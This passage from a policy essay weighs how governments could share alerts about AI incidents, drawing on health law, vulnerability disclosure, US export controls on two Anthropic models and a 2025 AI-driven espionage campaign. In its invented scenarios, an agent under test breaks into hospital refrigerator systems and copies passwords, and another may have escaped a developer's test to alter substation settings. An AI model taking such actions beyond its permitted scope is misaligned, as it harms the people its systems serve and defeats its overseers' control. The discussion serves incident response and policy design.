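The most useful facts in the first hours are mostly the least sensitive. Thurnherr (2025) proposes that the British and American AI safety institutes share some categories of information with their international network, withhold others and judge the rest case by case. An alerting system would have to sort the facts of a single incident in the same way within hours.

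Embarrassment doesn't justify secrecy, but a government or company can easily pass it off as a security concern. The Medicare breach embarrassed both OpenAI and the agency with weak security, and either could have said that the details were too sensitive to discuss. Someone other than the sender of a warning therefore needs to be able to check any claim that details must stay secret.

### Is health information safe to share?

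The health model assumes that governments can share the facts behind a warning. H5N1, a bird flu that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, has twice put that assumption in doubt.

In early 2007 Indonesia, which had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, stopped sending virus samples to the laboratories that track influenza for WHO. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without permission. Indonesia had supplied the virus for free and might not be able to afford the vaccine. Supari later suggested that the samples could end up in biological weapons, but the dispute was mainly about ownership and money. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 by agreeing that manufacturers that use the laboratory network would help pay for it and promise a share of their products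 in a pandemic.

Indonesia withheld virus samples but kept reporting human cases during 2007. (In mid-2008 Supari said the ministry would also stop announcing deaths one by one.) This was possible under the IHR because Article 6 calls for laboratory results and case numbers but does not mention samples. A state with an AI incident might similarly admit that something had happened but refuse to hand over the model or its logs. Other countries would still get the warning but would find it harder to study the threat.

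The other dispute was about security. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made altered H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. That December, an American biosecurity board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods or the mutations. The US government was supposed to find a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

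Nobody built such a system in time. Experts whom WHO convened in February 2012 favoured publishing everything after a delay, partly because nobody could quickly settle who would hold the details and who would qualify to see them. Laboratories in countries where H5N1 was circulating in poultry also wanted to know which mutations to look for, so the facts that might help a terrorist would also help to detect a dangerous strain. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case. Both papers had appeared by the end of June. The Dutch government had meanwhile made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending the final manuscript to *Science*.

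Some health information is therefore unsafe to share, but the information in a first notification is usually safe. A message about a cluster of sick people doesn't need to include a virus sample or a method for making the virus airborne. The ferret experiments also suggest that governments should decide who will receive restricted details before they have any to share.

Article 11 of the IHR would help little here because it mainly protects the government that reports. Its confidentiality rule covers what states send in notifications and consultations and what they report about risks abroad. WHO may release such information to the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. None of the article's conditions for release concerns whether the facts could help someone do harm. According to WHO's (2023) compilation of proposed amendments,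 Malaysia suggested addressing that risk more directly by having WHO keep notified information away from anyone involved in conflict or violence. The text that WHO circulated after states adopted amendments in 2024 contains no such rule in Article 6.

When the United States accepted the Regulations in 2006, it declared that reporting a health risk abroad would not be "practicable" if doing so would undermine its armed forces. Military secrecy can therefore limit even the reporting of health risks, though the problem comes up far less often there than it would with AI.

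### American models as security assets

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Mythos and Fable. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and another American company had alerted senior officials. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, even its own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

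Two weeks later the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. It relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The law firm Mayer Brown calls the letter unprecedented, partly because the department had previously advised that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. The new interpretation could make warnings harder to check. For example, if Washington warned Kenya about a dangerous behaviour in an American model, and using the model counted as an export, a Kenyan team might need an American licence to reproduce the behaviour.

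The flaw in the safeguards was a plausible subject for an alert. If it was serious enough to justify cutting off every foreign user, governments whose banks and hospitals might be targets had some interest in knowing about it. But the US government did not publish its letter at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, and the public learned of the order from Anthropic. US officials may have briefed allies privately.

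Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency designates which models the framework covers, based on classified tests. An American official might therefore be unable to tell a foreign colleague a model's score, even if the score was the reason for the warning.

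The White House finished its AI framework by the August deadline but didn't publish it. US allies were among those waiting to see the rules, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed the final text to companies at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people familiar with the text, reports that it had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. It is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*.

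Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, officials said they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists a seven-page text of the framework among them. Officials withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

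Some of those seven pages may well be sensitive, for example if they describe which model capabilities would worry the government. But instructions on whom a company should call would hardly help an attacker, and other countries would need them to connect their own systems. With a refusal this broad, outsiders can't tell the sensitive material from the harmless instructions. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sharply criticizes the secrecy but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

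RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the American measures as moving the question of who may use advanced models out of open politics and into national security. As a result, security officials, rather than the equivalent of a health ministry, would probably decide what an American warning includes. They may be reluctant to say much, but in September the United States proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

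A reporting scheme designed around national security can make its own reports harder to share. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a structured argument that a model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. They would then have 24 hours to notify a government agency of any event that weakens a claim in the argument. This is a good way to include near misses, because a claim can fail before anyone gets hurt. But each report would identify a safeguard that was weaker than the developer thought, which would be useful to an attacker or a rival. Before warning other countries, the agency would have to describe the event without revealing the failed claim.

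### How software companies share dangerous facts

People who find flaws in software have dealt with this problem for decades. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, and everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an embargo while the maker prepares a fix. The maker then releases the fix with a public notice, and the technical details come out at the same time or somewhat later. The finder usually sets a deadline so that the maker doesn't delay indefinitely. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days in most cases.

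Embargoes can work even with many parties. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could have used it to send people who typed in their bank's address to a fake site. Kaminsky met a small group of specialists in March, and on 8 July the major software makers released their fixes together. Kaminsky asked everyone to install the fix at once and wait another month for the details. The details leaked after 13 days, but they had stayed secret for more than three months while the makers prepared.

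A company that decides for itself whom to warn can leave out the government. In 2017 researchers told Intel and other chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws affecting most modern processors. Intel told some of its large customers, reportedly including Chinese companies, but the US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the news in January 2018. An AI company might likewise warn its customers before it warns governments.

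The EU has turned part of this practice into law. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The same first two deadlines apply to severe security incidents, with a final report due within a month. These duties have applied since 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act's other rules take effect, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that the duties also bind organisations that support open-source software, to the extent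 that they help develop it.

A manufacturer reports only once, through a platform described in *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA normally sees the report at the same time as the national response team that receives it. Under Article 16 of the Act, that team must then pass the report without delay to its counterparts wherever in the EU the manufacturer sells the product. In exceptional circumstances the team may wait on justified cybersecurity grounds, such as an embargo, but only for as long as strictly necessary. It must immediately tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it will pass the report on.

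An even stricter rule applies to a few reports, such as those whose circulation would itself create an imminent and high risk or harm a member state's essential interests. ENISA at first receives only four facts about these reports: that the manufacturer has filed one, what the product is in general terms, what kind of attack is involved, and that there are security grounds for withholding the rest. If ENISA thinks these facts point to a systemic risk, it must recommend that the national team circulate the full report.

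This is a good model for AI alerts because a government can withhold the details while still disclosing that it is withholding something. It also requires whoever wants a delay to justify it. But the duty is less than three months old, so little is known about how national teams use it. Many AI incidents also fall outside it. A model offered only as an online service is probably not a "product" under the Act, and it is unclear whether an agent that breaks into a system while trying to finish a task counts as the "malicious actor" in the definition of an exploited flaw.

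In October 2023 dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against a draft of the Act, objecting to governments receiving such reports so early. They warned that a store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers and that governments might use the flaws for spying. They had some reason to worry, because since 2021 China has required companies to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that this helped Chinese state hackers exploit more unknown flaws. An alert that explained an unfixed flaw to every government would enable some of them to exploit it.

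AI also lacks the kind of fix that ends an embargo. A software maker can usually repair a flaw, but a developer may be unable to remove a dangerous ability from a model without withdrawing it, and nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. An embargo on AI details therefore needs a fixed end date, which the sender can extend only by giving new reasons. Chatham House's experts doubt that restrictions on models can fully prevent their spread. If they are right, secrecy about an ability mainly gains time, and the sender should have to explain how it will use that time.

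### An alert in two tiers

An AI alert could use this arrangement, with a general notice for every state and a restricted annex for those who have to act on the details. Suppose an agent being tested by Larkspur, an invented AI developer, gets into the systems contractors use to remotely control hospital refrigerators that hold vaccines and blood. The agent copies passwords at 23 hospitals in four countries before Larkspur notices, and the flaw it used has no fix yet.

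| | General notice, to every state at once | Restricted annex, to those who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An agent that Larkspur was testing entered systems that control hospital refrigerators and copied passwords | Product name and version, and an explanation of the flaw, for the manufacturer and the affected states' response teams |
| Timing | First known entry on 2 March at 21:00 UTC; Larkspur noticed on 4 March at 07:30 UTC | A timeline for each hospital |
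| Affected | Hospitals in four named countries, and probably others | Names of the 23 hospitals, each sent only to its own government |
| Status | Larkspur has stopped the agent, but others may have the passwords | Where the agent stored the passwords |
| Certainty | Larkspur has confirmed that AI was involved; nobody knows of harm to patients | Gaps in Larkspur's logs |
| What to do | Turn off outside control of hospital refrigerators, change the passwords and check temperatures by hand | How to keep the system running safely until a fix arrives |
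| What to look for | Connections since 2 March from a list of internet addresses | How to tell from a system's files whether the agent changed anything |
| Withheld | The method, until the manufacturer releases a fix or until 18 March, whichever comes first | The full logs and the model's test results, which go only to Larkspur's regulator |
| Contact | A duty officer, at any hour; next update in 12 hours | The same officer, over an encrypted line |

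The general notice names Larkspur because the name doesn't help an attacker, and leaving it out would make it easy for the home state to protect its company from embarrassment. Neither column gives the model's scores, so a rival would learn little about the model's abilities except that it could do this.

Leaving out the product's name is a harder decision. Naming it would show attackers where to look for the flaw, but without the name, every hospital with remotely controlled refrigerators has to turn off outside control. If only one in fifty used the faulty product, the other 49 would do so unnecessarily. Withholding the name seems reasonable here because checking refrigerators by hand for two weeks is tedious but bearable. If the precaution were to shut down an electricity grid, the general notice would have to include the name.

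The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, which is a reason to send the annex to only a few governments. Suppose that each government independently has a 1% chance of leaking a document within a week. If 195 governments have the document, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 86%. If ten have it, the chance is about 10%. For the same reason, the general notice should contain only facts that would do little damage if they became public the next day.

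As a main rule, a state should receive the annex if it has affected organisations or can help with the fix, whether or not it is an ally of the sender. If one of the 23 hospitals were in China, the American government might not want to send anything, but withholding the annex would leave Chinese patients at risk and could lead China to withhold its own warnings later. Sharing is easier under the table's rule that each government receives only the names of its own hospitals, though China's response team would still learn what the flaw is. If the home state refused to share even that much, the manufacturer could work directly with the hospital.

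Response teams already label such messages using the Traffic Light Protocol, which has four main labels, from red, for the named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. The labels aren't legally binding, but other teams may stop sending anything to a team that ignores them.

### Can anyone verify or use a message without the details?

A sceptic could object that the general notice would have governments disrupt hospitals without evidence they could check for themselves. South Africa's warning about Omicron was useful partly because its scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence, so laboratories elsewhere could look for it in their own samples. If South Africa had said only that a new variant existed, the Dutch would have had nothing to compare their samples with.

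An AI alert needs an equivalent of the sequence. In the Larkspur notice, this is the list of internet addresses, which any hospital can compare with its own records without learning how the agent got in. A match would be good evidence that the warning is true, but finding no match would be weaker evidence that the hospital is safe, because the list may be incomplete or the hospital may not have kept records.

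People can also act on a warning they don't fully understand if they trust somebody who does. When Kaminsky asked the world to install an unexplained fix, some specialists suspected hype. He briefed two of the doubters by telephone, and they told everyone else to take the warning seriously. The international body in an AI regime could similarly have a few cleared technical staff read the annex and state whether it supports the notice. But each additional person briefed is another who could leak the details. In Kaminsky's case, the employer of one of the two doubters revealed the details on 21 July when it published a post by mistake, after another researcher had guessed the flaw.

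A cryptographic hash could also stop a company from quietly changing its story. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Larkspur could compute the hash of its full report and print it in the general notice. It would add some random text to the report first, so that nobody could use the hash to test guesses about the contents. When the report came out, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the text was the original. This would show what Larkspur had said on the first day, though not whether it was true. That would be useful, given that OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach changed after its first email.

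Kaminsky's case also shows a drawback of asking people to act without telling them why. About two weeks after the fix came out, roughly half of the servers that people tested on Kaminsky's website were still vulnerable. Some administrators were surely just busy, but a fuller explanation might have persuaded others to hurry.

The objection succeeds when a notice gives recipients nothing to look for or act on. Suppose a company finds that its model has given an unidentified user serious help with a nerve agent. If a notice told every state only this, it would cause alarm, and few governments could check it or use it to protect anyone. The police in the user's likely country could use the account details, and other developers could search their own logs for the same questions. The annex would therefore contain nearly everything of value, and the general notice could reasonably wait until investigators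 knew which countries were in danger.

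## What changes when someone caused the event on purpose?

Someone who asks a model for help with a nerve agent may be planning an attack, and an attacker can lie, hide and read the news. Most outbreaks involve no attacker, but the IHR also cover disease that someone spreads on purpose. The states that negotiated them argued about this until the last session.

### Attacks in health law

Article 7 of the International Health Regulations applies when a state has evidence of an unexpected or unusual public health event on its territory, "irrespective of origin or source", that may amount to an international emergency. The state must give WHO all relevant public health information, and the usual duty to notify WHO within 24 hours applies in full. Although the article doesn't mention attacks, a government that suspects someone of spreading anthrax must therefore warn WHO, as it would for a natural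 outbreak.

Earlier drafts of the International Health Regulations would have required a state with evidence of an intentional release of a biological, chemical or radiological agent to give WHO information, materials and samples, according to Fidler's *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*. The United States wanted this rule, while Brazil and Iran wanted to delete it. A group of ten South American countries saw no need for it because the general duty to notify already covered such events. Critics also feared that WHO would be drawn into disputes over weapons of mass destruction and lose its reputation for neutrality. In May 2005 the negotiators kept the duty to share information but dropped the requirement to provide samples and every mention of intentional release. Fidler finds it unclear what the resulting article adds to the ordinary duty to notify, since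 Annex 2 already requires states to consider whether an event is unusual.

After the negotiations ended, states still disagreed about whether they had to report deliberate releases. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Health Regulations (2005)* reproduces an American declaration that states must notify WHO of emergencies from "natural, accidental or deliberate release", and an Iranian objection that most negotiators had "categorically rejected" this interpretation. The American reading seems right, because the Regulations define disease "irrespective of origin or source". WHO's regional office for the Americas describes the duty equally broadly (PAHO, 2023).

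The vague wording is useful because it lets a government report an unusual event under Article 7 and leave the cause open. Under the drafts, a government that invoked the special rule would have been announcing that it had evidence of an attack, possibly before its laboratories had finished their tests.

### Who investigates an alleged attack

WHO deals only with the health side of an attack. Under Article 6, it must immediately pass on any notification that falls within another international body's remit, such as that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. No such agency exists for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, has 187 parties but no inspectors. A party that suspects another can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

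Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024), in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, count two formal consultations. Cuba called for the first in 1997, accusing the United States of spreading a plant pest. Russia called for the second in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of weapons-related work. Neither reached a conclusion, which would have required the accuser and the accused to agree.

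The remaining route is the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly set up in 1987. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, no other international mechanism can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons. Any UN member can request an investigation, and the Secretary-General can launch one without asking the Security Council. But the investigators can't enter a country that refuses to cooperate. In 1981 and 1982, before the Mechanism had its present form, UN experts tried to investigate alleged chemical and toxin attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The accused governments kept them away from the sites, and the experts could not reach a firm conclusion.

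Nobody has used the Mechanism for a biological case. Its last investigation, in Syria in 2013, confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin at Ghouta, near Damascus. The inspectors were already in Damascus on the day of the attack and still needed 26 days to report, although they only had to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, not who. If the IHR required such a finding before notification, its 24-hour deadline would be meaningless.

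### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The weapons programme behind the accident was deliberate, however, and violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had ratified four years earlier. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The United States raised the matter under the Convention in 1980, but the Soviet government kept to the meat story. Boris Yeltsin, by then the president of Russia, finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the release.

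The Soviet Union had no duty to notify WHO, because anthrax was not then on the list of notifiable diseases. Under the present rules it would have one, since the outbreak was serious and unusual. But a government hiding an illegal weapons programme would probably ignore the duty, and the outbreak would have been hard to detect from abroad. Anthrax almost never passes from person to person, so no sick traveller would have carried the evidence out of the country. A Russian émigré magazine in West Germany did publish an account later that year. WHO could now ask Moscow to verify such an account, but Moscow could reply within 24 hours that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

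The Secretary-General's Mechanism might not have helped either, even if it had existed. Jakob and colleagues note that its mandate covers only the use of biological weapons, which does not include a leak from a laboratory.

The meat story was also dangerous health advice. Some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after breathing in the spores, so an honest warning could have directed antibiotics to everyone who had been downwind. But explaining how the spores had travelled would have pointed to the laboratory, and the government could not say who was in danger without revealing its own responsibility.

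### How intent gets in the way of an alert

When the state that should notify others caused the event itself, as at Sverdlovsk, it will not notify them. The alert then depends on someone outside that state's control having evidence and being able to share it.

Unlike a virus, an attacker can also read the alert and adapt. A hacker who learns that companies are looking for certain traces can stop leaving them. This is a good reason to limit what an alert contains, but usually a poor reason to delay it. Suppose an AI agent breaks into five companies an hour, and companies need six hours to protect themselves after a warning. If governments warn them immediately, the agent breaks into 30 more companies. If governments wait 48 hours while investigators look for the culprit, it breaks into another 240 first. The attacker may speed up after reading the warning, but could also do so after a late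 one. Even if investigators were certain to catch the attacker within the 48 hours, waiting would reduce the number of victims only if an early warning made the agent more than eight times faster.

Espionage is different because a spy may already be inside a few systems and want to stay there. A public warning could prompt the spy to hide better before the victims have checked their systems. It therefore makes sense to warn the victims privately first and everyone else soon afterwards.

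Police and intelligence services often want silence for longer because they may be watching the attacker, collecting evidence or protecting an informant. They can rarely say when they will have finished, so their requests delay an alert and can stop it altogether if nobody sets a limit. Under American securities rules, a listed company must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Attorney General can postpone this for national security or public safety, but at first for no more than 30 days. An AI alert would need a much shorter limit, perhaps hours, but the same requirement that a named official ask for the delay. Investigators also seldom need silence about everything, and can keep a suspect's identity secret while hospitals change their passwords.

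Finally, a warning can sound like an accusation. Reporting an attack from a neighbour's territory may provoke that neighbour, and a government that expects retaliation may say nothing. It can usually still send the warning if it leaves out the culprit. An alert system that carried accusations would also attract false ones. Jakob and colleagues, for example, describe Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine as a disinformation campaign without credible evidence. A standard form with no space for a culprit would be less useful for propaganda, though a government could still report an attack that never happened.

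### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code, in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the users tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. AI did 80–90% of the work. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after noticing the activity, and attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

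If that attribution is right, China was never going to notify anyone, but an American company had the evidence in its logs and could report the attack itself. AI misuse can therefore be easier to report than a secret weapons accident, since an attacker who rents a foreign company's model leaves evidence with that company. This helps much less when the attacker is the company's own government. If an American agency had used Claude to spy on thirty foreign organisations, secrecy laws might have prevented Anthropic from telling them. An alert would then depend on the victims noticing the intrusion, and their governments would need to be able to send one without the involvement of the developer's home state.

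Fear of tipping off the attackers can't explain the whole delay before the public disclosure. Anthropic was banning their accounts in September, so they already knew that someone had noticed. The victims may have needed time to repair their systems, or the authorities may have asked for quiet, but Anthropic's published account doesn't include a reason for the delay. At the end of the ten days, a short notice to all governments could have described the types of target and the signs of intrusion without naming China. Chinese officials would have received it too, but the attackers need not have learned much from it that they hadn't already learned from the bans.

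The November disclosure did roughly the opposite, naming a culprit but giving no list of traces that other organisations could look for in their own records. It also didn't set out the evidence for blaming China. Anthropic shared information with industry partners too, so some defenders probably received more. But a company in a country without such partners learned whom to suspect and had little way to check whether it was a victim.

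### The warnings of late 2026

A year later, officials were warning about AI-assisted attacks in general. On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also includes a forecast of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

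By 24 November the NCSC had found that AI-driven attacks had increased in several sectors since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It named six of the hacking tools involved but did not blame any country or group. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these tools. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). On 5 December Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

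The November warnings show that officials can tell people a lot about deliberate attacks without saying who is behind them. The FBI's description of the tools' users is a useful compromise, because it helps a defence ministry judge its risk by saying that states are among them, but accuses no particular state. The NCSC also said that the tools are easy to detect and that future ones might be stealthier, which could give attackers ideas. But the warning helped defenders more than attackers, because the agency had found no new weaknesses and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

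These warnings concern a trend, which is easier to publicise than a single attack because no victim has to admit anything and no investigation depends on secrecy. They also describe attacks that a developer may be unable to see. According to the NCSC, attackers were using cheap open models or buying access from illegal resellers. A reseller hides the customer's identity, though the developer still has the requests in its logs. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers, no foreign developer can observe the attack as one did in 2025.

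### Can an alert leave out the culprit?

Governments could respond to these difficulties by separating the alert from attribution. They would first warn one another about what had happened and how to stay safe, then work out who was responsible through a separate process. Health officials have done this without knowing that they faced an attack. In September and October 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, caught salmonella from restaurant food. Officials had restaurants close their salad bars, and at first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. About a year later, investigators found the same strain in a laboratory run by a religious commune, whose members had contaminated the food to influence a local election. Closing the salad bars was sensible whether the cause was poor hygiene or a crime, but the culprits stayed free in the meantime and could have attempted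 another attack.

A hard case for AI would be an event that looks equally like an accident and an attack. Suppose someone or something starts changing settings at electricity substations in three neighbouring countries, and two towns lose power. The commands arrive faster than anyone could type, so engineers suspect an AI agent. The agent might have escaped from a developer's test or might belong to a hostile state.

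| Part of the first alert | If it was an accident | If it was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, when and where | The same | The same |
| Advice to other grid operators: block outside commands and run substations by hand | The same | The same |
| Request that AI developers check their logs | Could end the event within hours | Helps only if the attacker is using a developer's service |
| Traces to look for | Safe to publish | Better sent only to operators and developers |
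| What to expect next | More of the same until someone stops the agent | A pause, a new target or a new approach |

The facts and the advice are the most urgent parts, and neither depends on the cause, so governments can send both within the first hour, marked "cause unknown". They can handle the traces as if the incident were an attack, sending them privately to grid operators and the major developers. If the incident turns out to be an accident, this does little harm, because the one company that needs to recognise its own agent will still have received the traces.

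The Hugging Face break-in was a milder case of this kind, because it looked like an ordinary attack until OpenAI recognised its own models. Waiting to identify the culprit before sending an alert would have delayed it by five days, and guessing would probably have produced the wrong answer. Mistakenly blaming a foreign government could have been dangerous.

The separation fails when the safety advice implicates someone. Suppose the commands to the substations came through a maintenance connection that only a fourth country's grid company uses. Operators need to know to cut that connection, but telling them will look like blaming the fourth country, much as the direction of the wind would have incriminated the Soviet army. The alert should name the connection anyway, because people may otherwise lose power or suffer worse harm. It can add that somebody may have hijacked the connection, which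 is true of most routes that attackers use. The fourth country will still be angry, and a sender that depends on it for gas or trade might keep quiet.

A wrongly suspected country also needs a way to clear its name. In 1992 Armenia asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate Azerbaijan's claim that Armenia had used chemical weapons, and the investigators found no evidence. There is no equivalent international mechanism for cyberattacks, so governments and companies mostly publish their own accusations and the accused deny them. An AI alerting body could warn the grid operators without such a mechanism. But if the fourth country offered to open its grid company's logs, someone would have to be ready to examine them, and the three countries without power would have to trust whoever did.

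## Do AI incidents spread too fast for an alert to help?

A warning about the substations is useful to other grid operators only if it arrives while they still have something to protect. The same condition applies to any alert:

time to detect + time to assess + time to notify + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

The International Health Regulations (IHR) set firm deadlines, 72 hours in total, for assessing an event and notifying the WHO. Even a late alert is rarely useless, because a disease that has already killed people in one city may not have reached the next. The faster the harm grows, the more value an alert loses with each hour of delay.

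### How much can happen in 24 hours?

Things that spread often grow exponentially at first. If N₀ is the number of cases at the start and d is the doubling time, the number after a time t is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

If a disease doubles every three days, 100 cases become 126 in 24 hours and 200 in the full 72 hours that the IHR allow. Those extra cases matter, but health officials can still respond to 200 cases in much the same way as to 100.

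Slammer, a computer worm that copied itself from one computer to another without human help, appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 computers. If a government had used all of a 24-hour deadline to send a warning, the warning would have come more than 23 hours after the worm had reached most vulnerable computers.

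| | Doubling time | Growth in 1 hour | Growth in 24 hours | Growth in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | Runs out of targets | Runs out of targets | Runs out of targets |
| Code Red, a worm of 2001 | 37 minutes | × 3.1 | Runs out of targets | Runs out of targets |
| Imagined fast AI worm | 1 hour | × 2 | × 17 million, if it finds enough targets | Runs out of targets |
| Imagined slow AI worm | 2 days | × 1.01 | × 1.41 | × 2.8 |
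| Disease | 3 days | × 1.01 | × 1.26 | × 2 |

Better detection can't solve the problem of a worm like Slammer. If officials notice an outbreak at 100 cases and can cope with up to 1,600, they have four doublings to act, which is 12 days for the disease and 34 seconds for Slammer. Noticing it at 50 cases instead would gain them three days for the disease and 8.5 seconds for Slammer.

Even so, warnings could help with Slammer both before and after it spread. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking its traffic. This didn't limit the number of infections, but it reduced the congestion that had been disrupting cash machines and flights. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, notes that Microsoft had released a fix the previous July. The warning about the flaw went out six months before the worm and could have prevented the outbreak, but too few administrators acted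 on it.

### How fast are health alerts?

Health alerts are fairly slow even for a disease that doubles every three days. In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former head of the US disease control agency, and colleagues proposed a target called 7-1-7. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start and notify the responsible public health authority within one more day. Officials should then complete the early response within another seven days, which includes starting an investigation and confirming the cause in a laboratory. WHO has since adopted the target in its work programme, according to a study from Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. If health workers and officials only just meet all three deadlines, the outbreak has 15 days to grow, which is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

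*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Most of the outbreaks took longer than the 7-1-7 target allows.

| Stage | Target | Median | Slowest | Share that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 157 days | 54% |
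| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 24 days | 71% |
| Early response | 7 days | 8 days | 72 days | 49% |
| All three | | | | 27% |

Officials chose these events partly because they had good records of them, so a random sample might well look worse. But notification was clearly the fastest stage. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, which a notification deadline would not have changed.

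COVID-19 followed a similar pattern. On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan posted a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia, and WHO's office in China found it on the commission's website. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for verification on 1 January. They replied on 3 January, after about two days instead of the 24 hours in Article 10, and by then there were 44 known cases. On 5 January WHO warned other governments and published its own notice.

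WHO's global warning came five days after the first public notice, which is slower than the rules are meant to achieve, but the longer delays came before and after that week. People had been falling ill since the first half of December, and Wuhan did not shut down until 23 January, 18 days after the warning. In those 18 days, infections grew 8-fold if they were doubling every six days, or 64-fold if they were doubling every three. Early estimates of the doubling time varied at least that much. A reply from Beijing one day sooner would have made little difference unless somebody had used the extra day.

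### Software that spreads by itself

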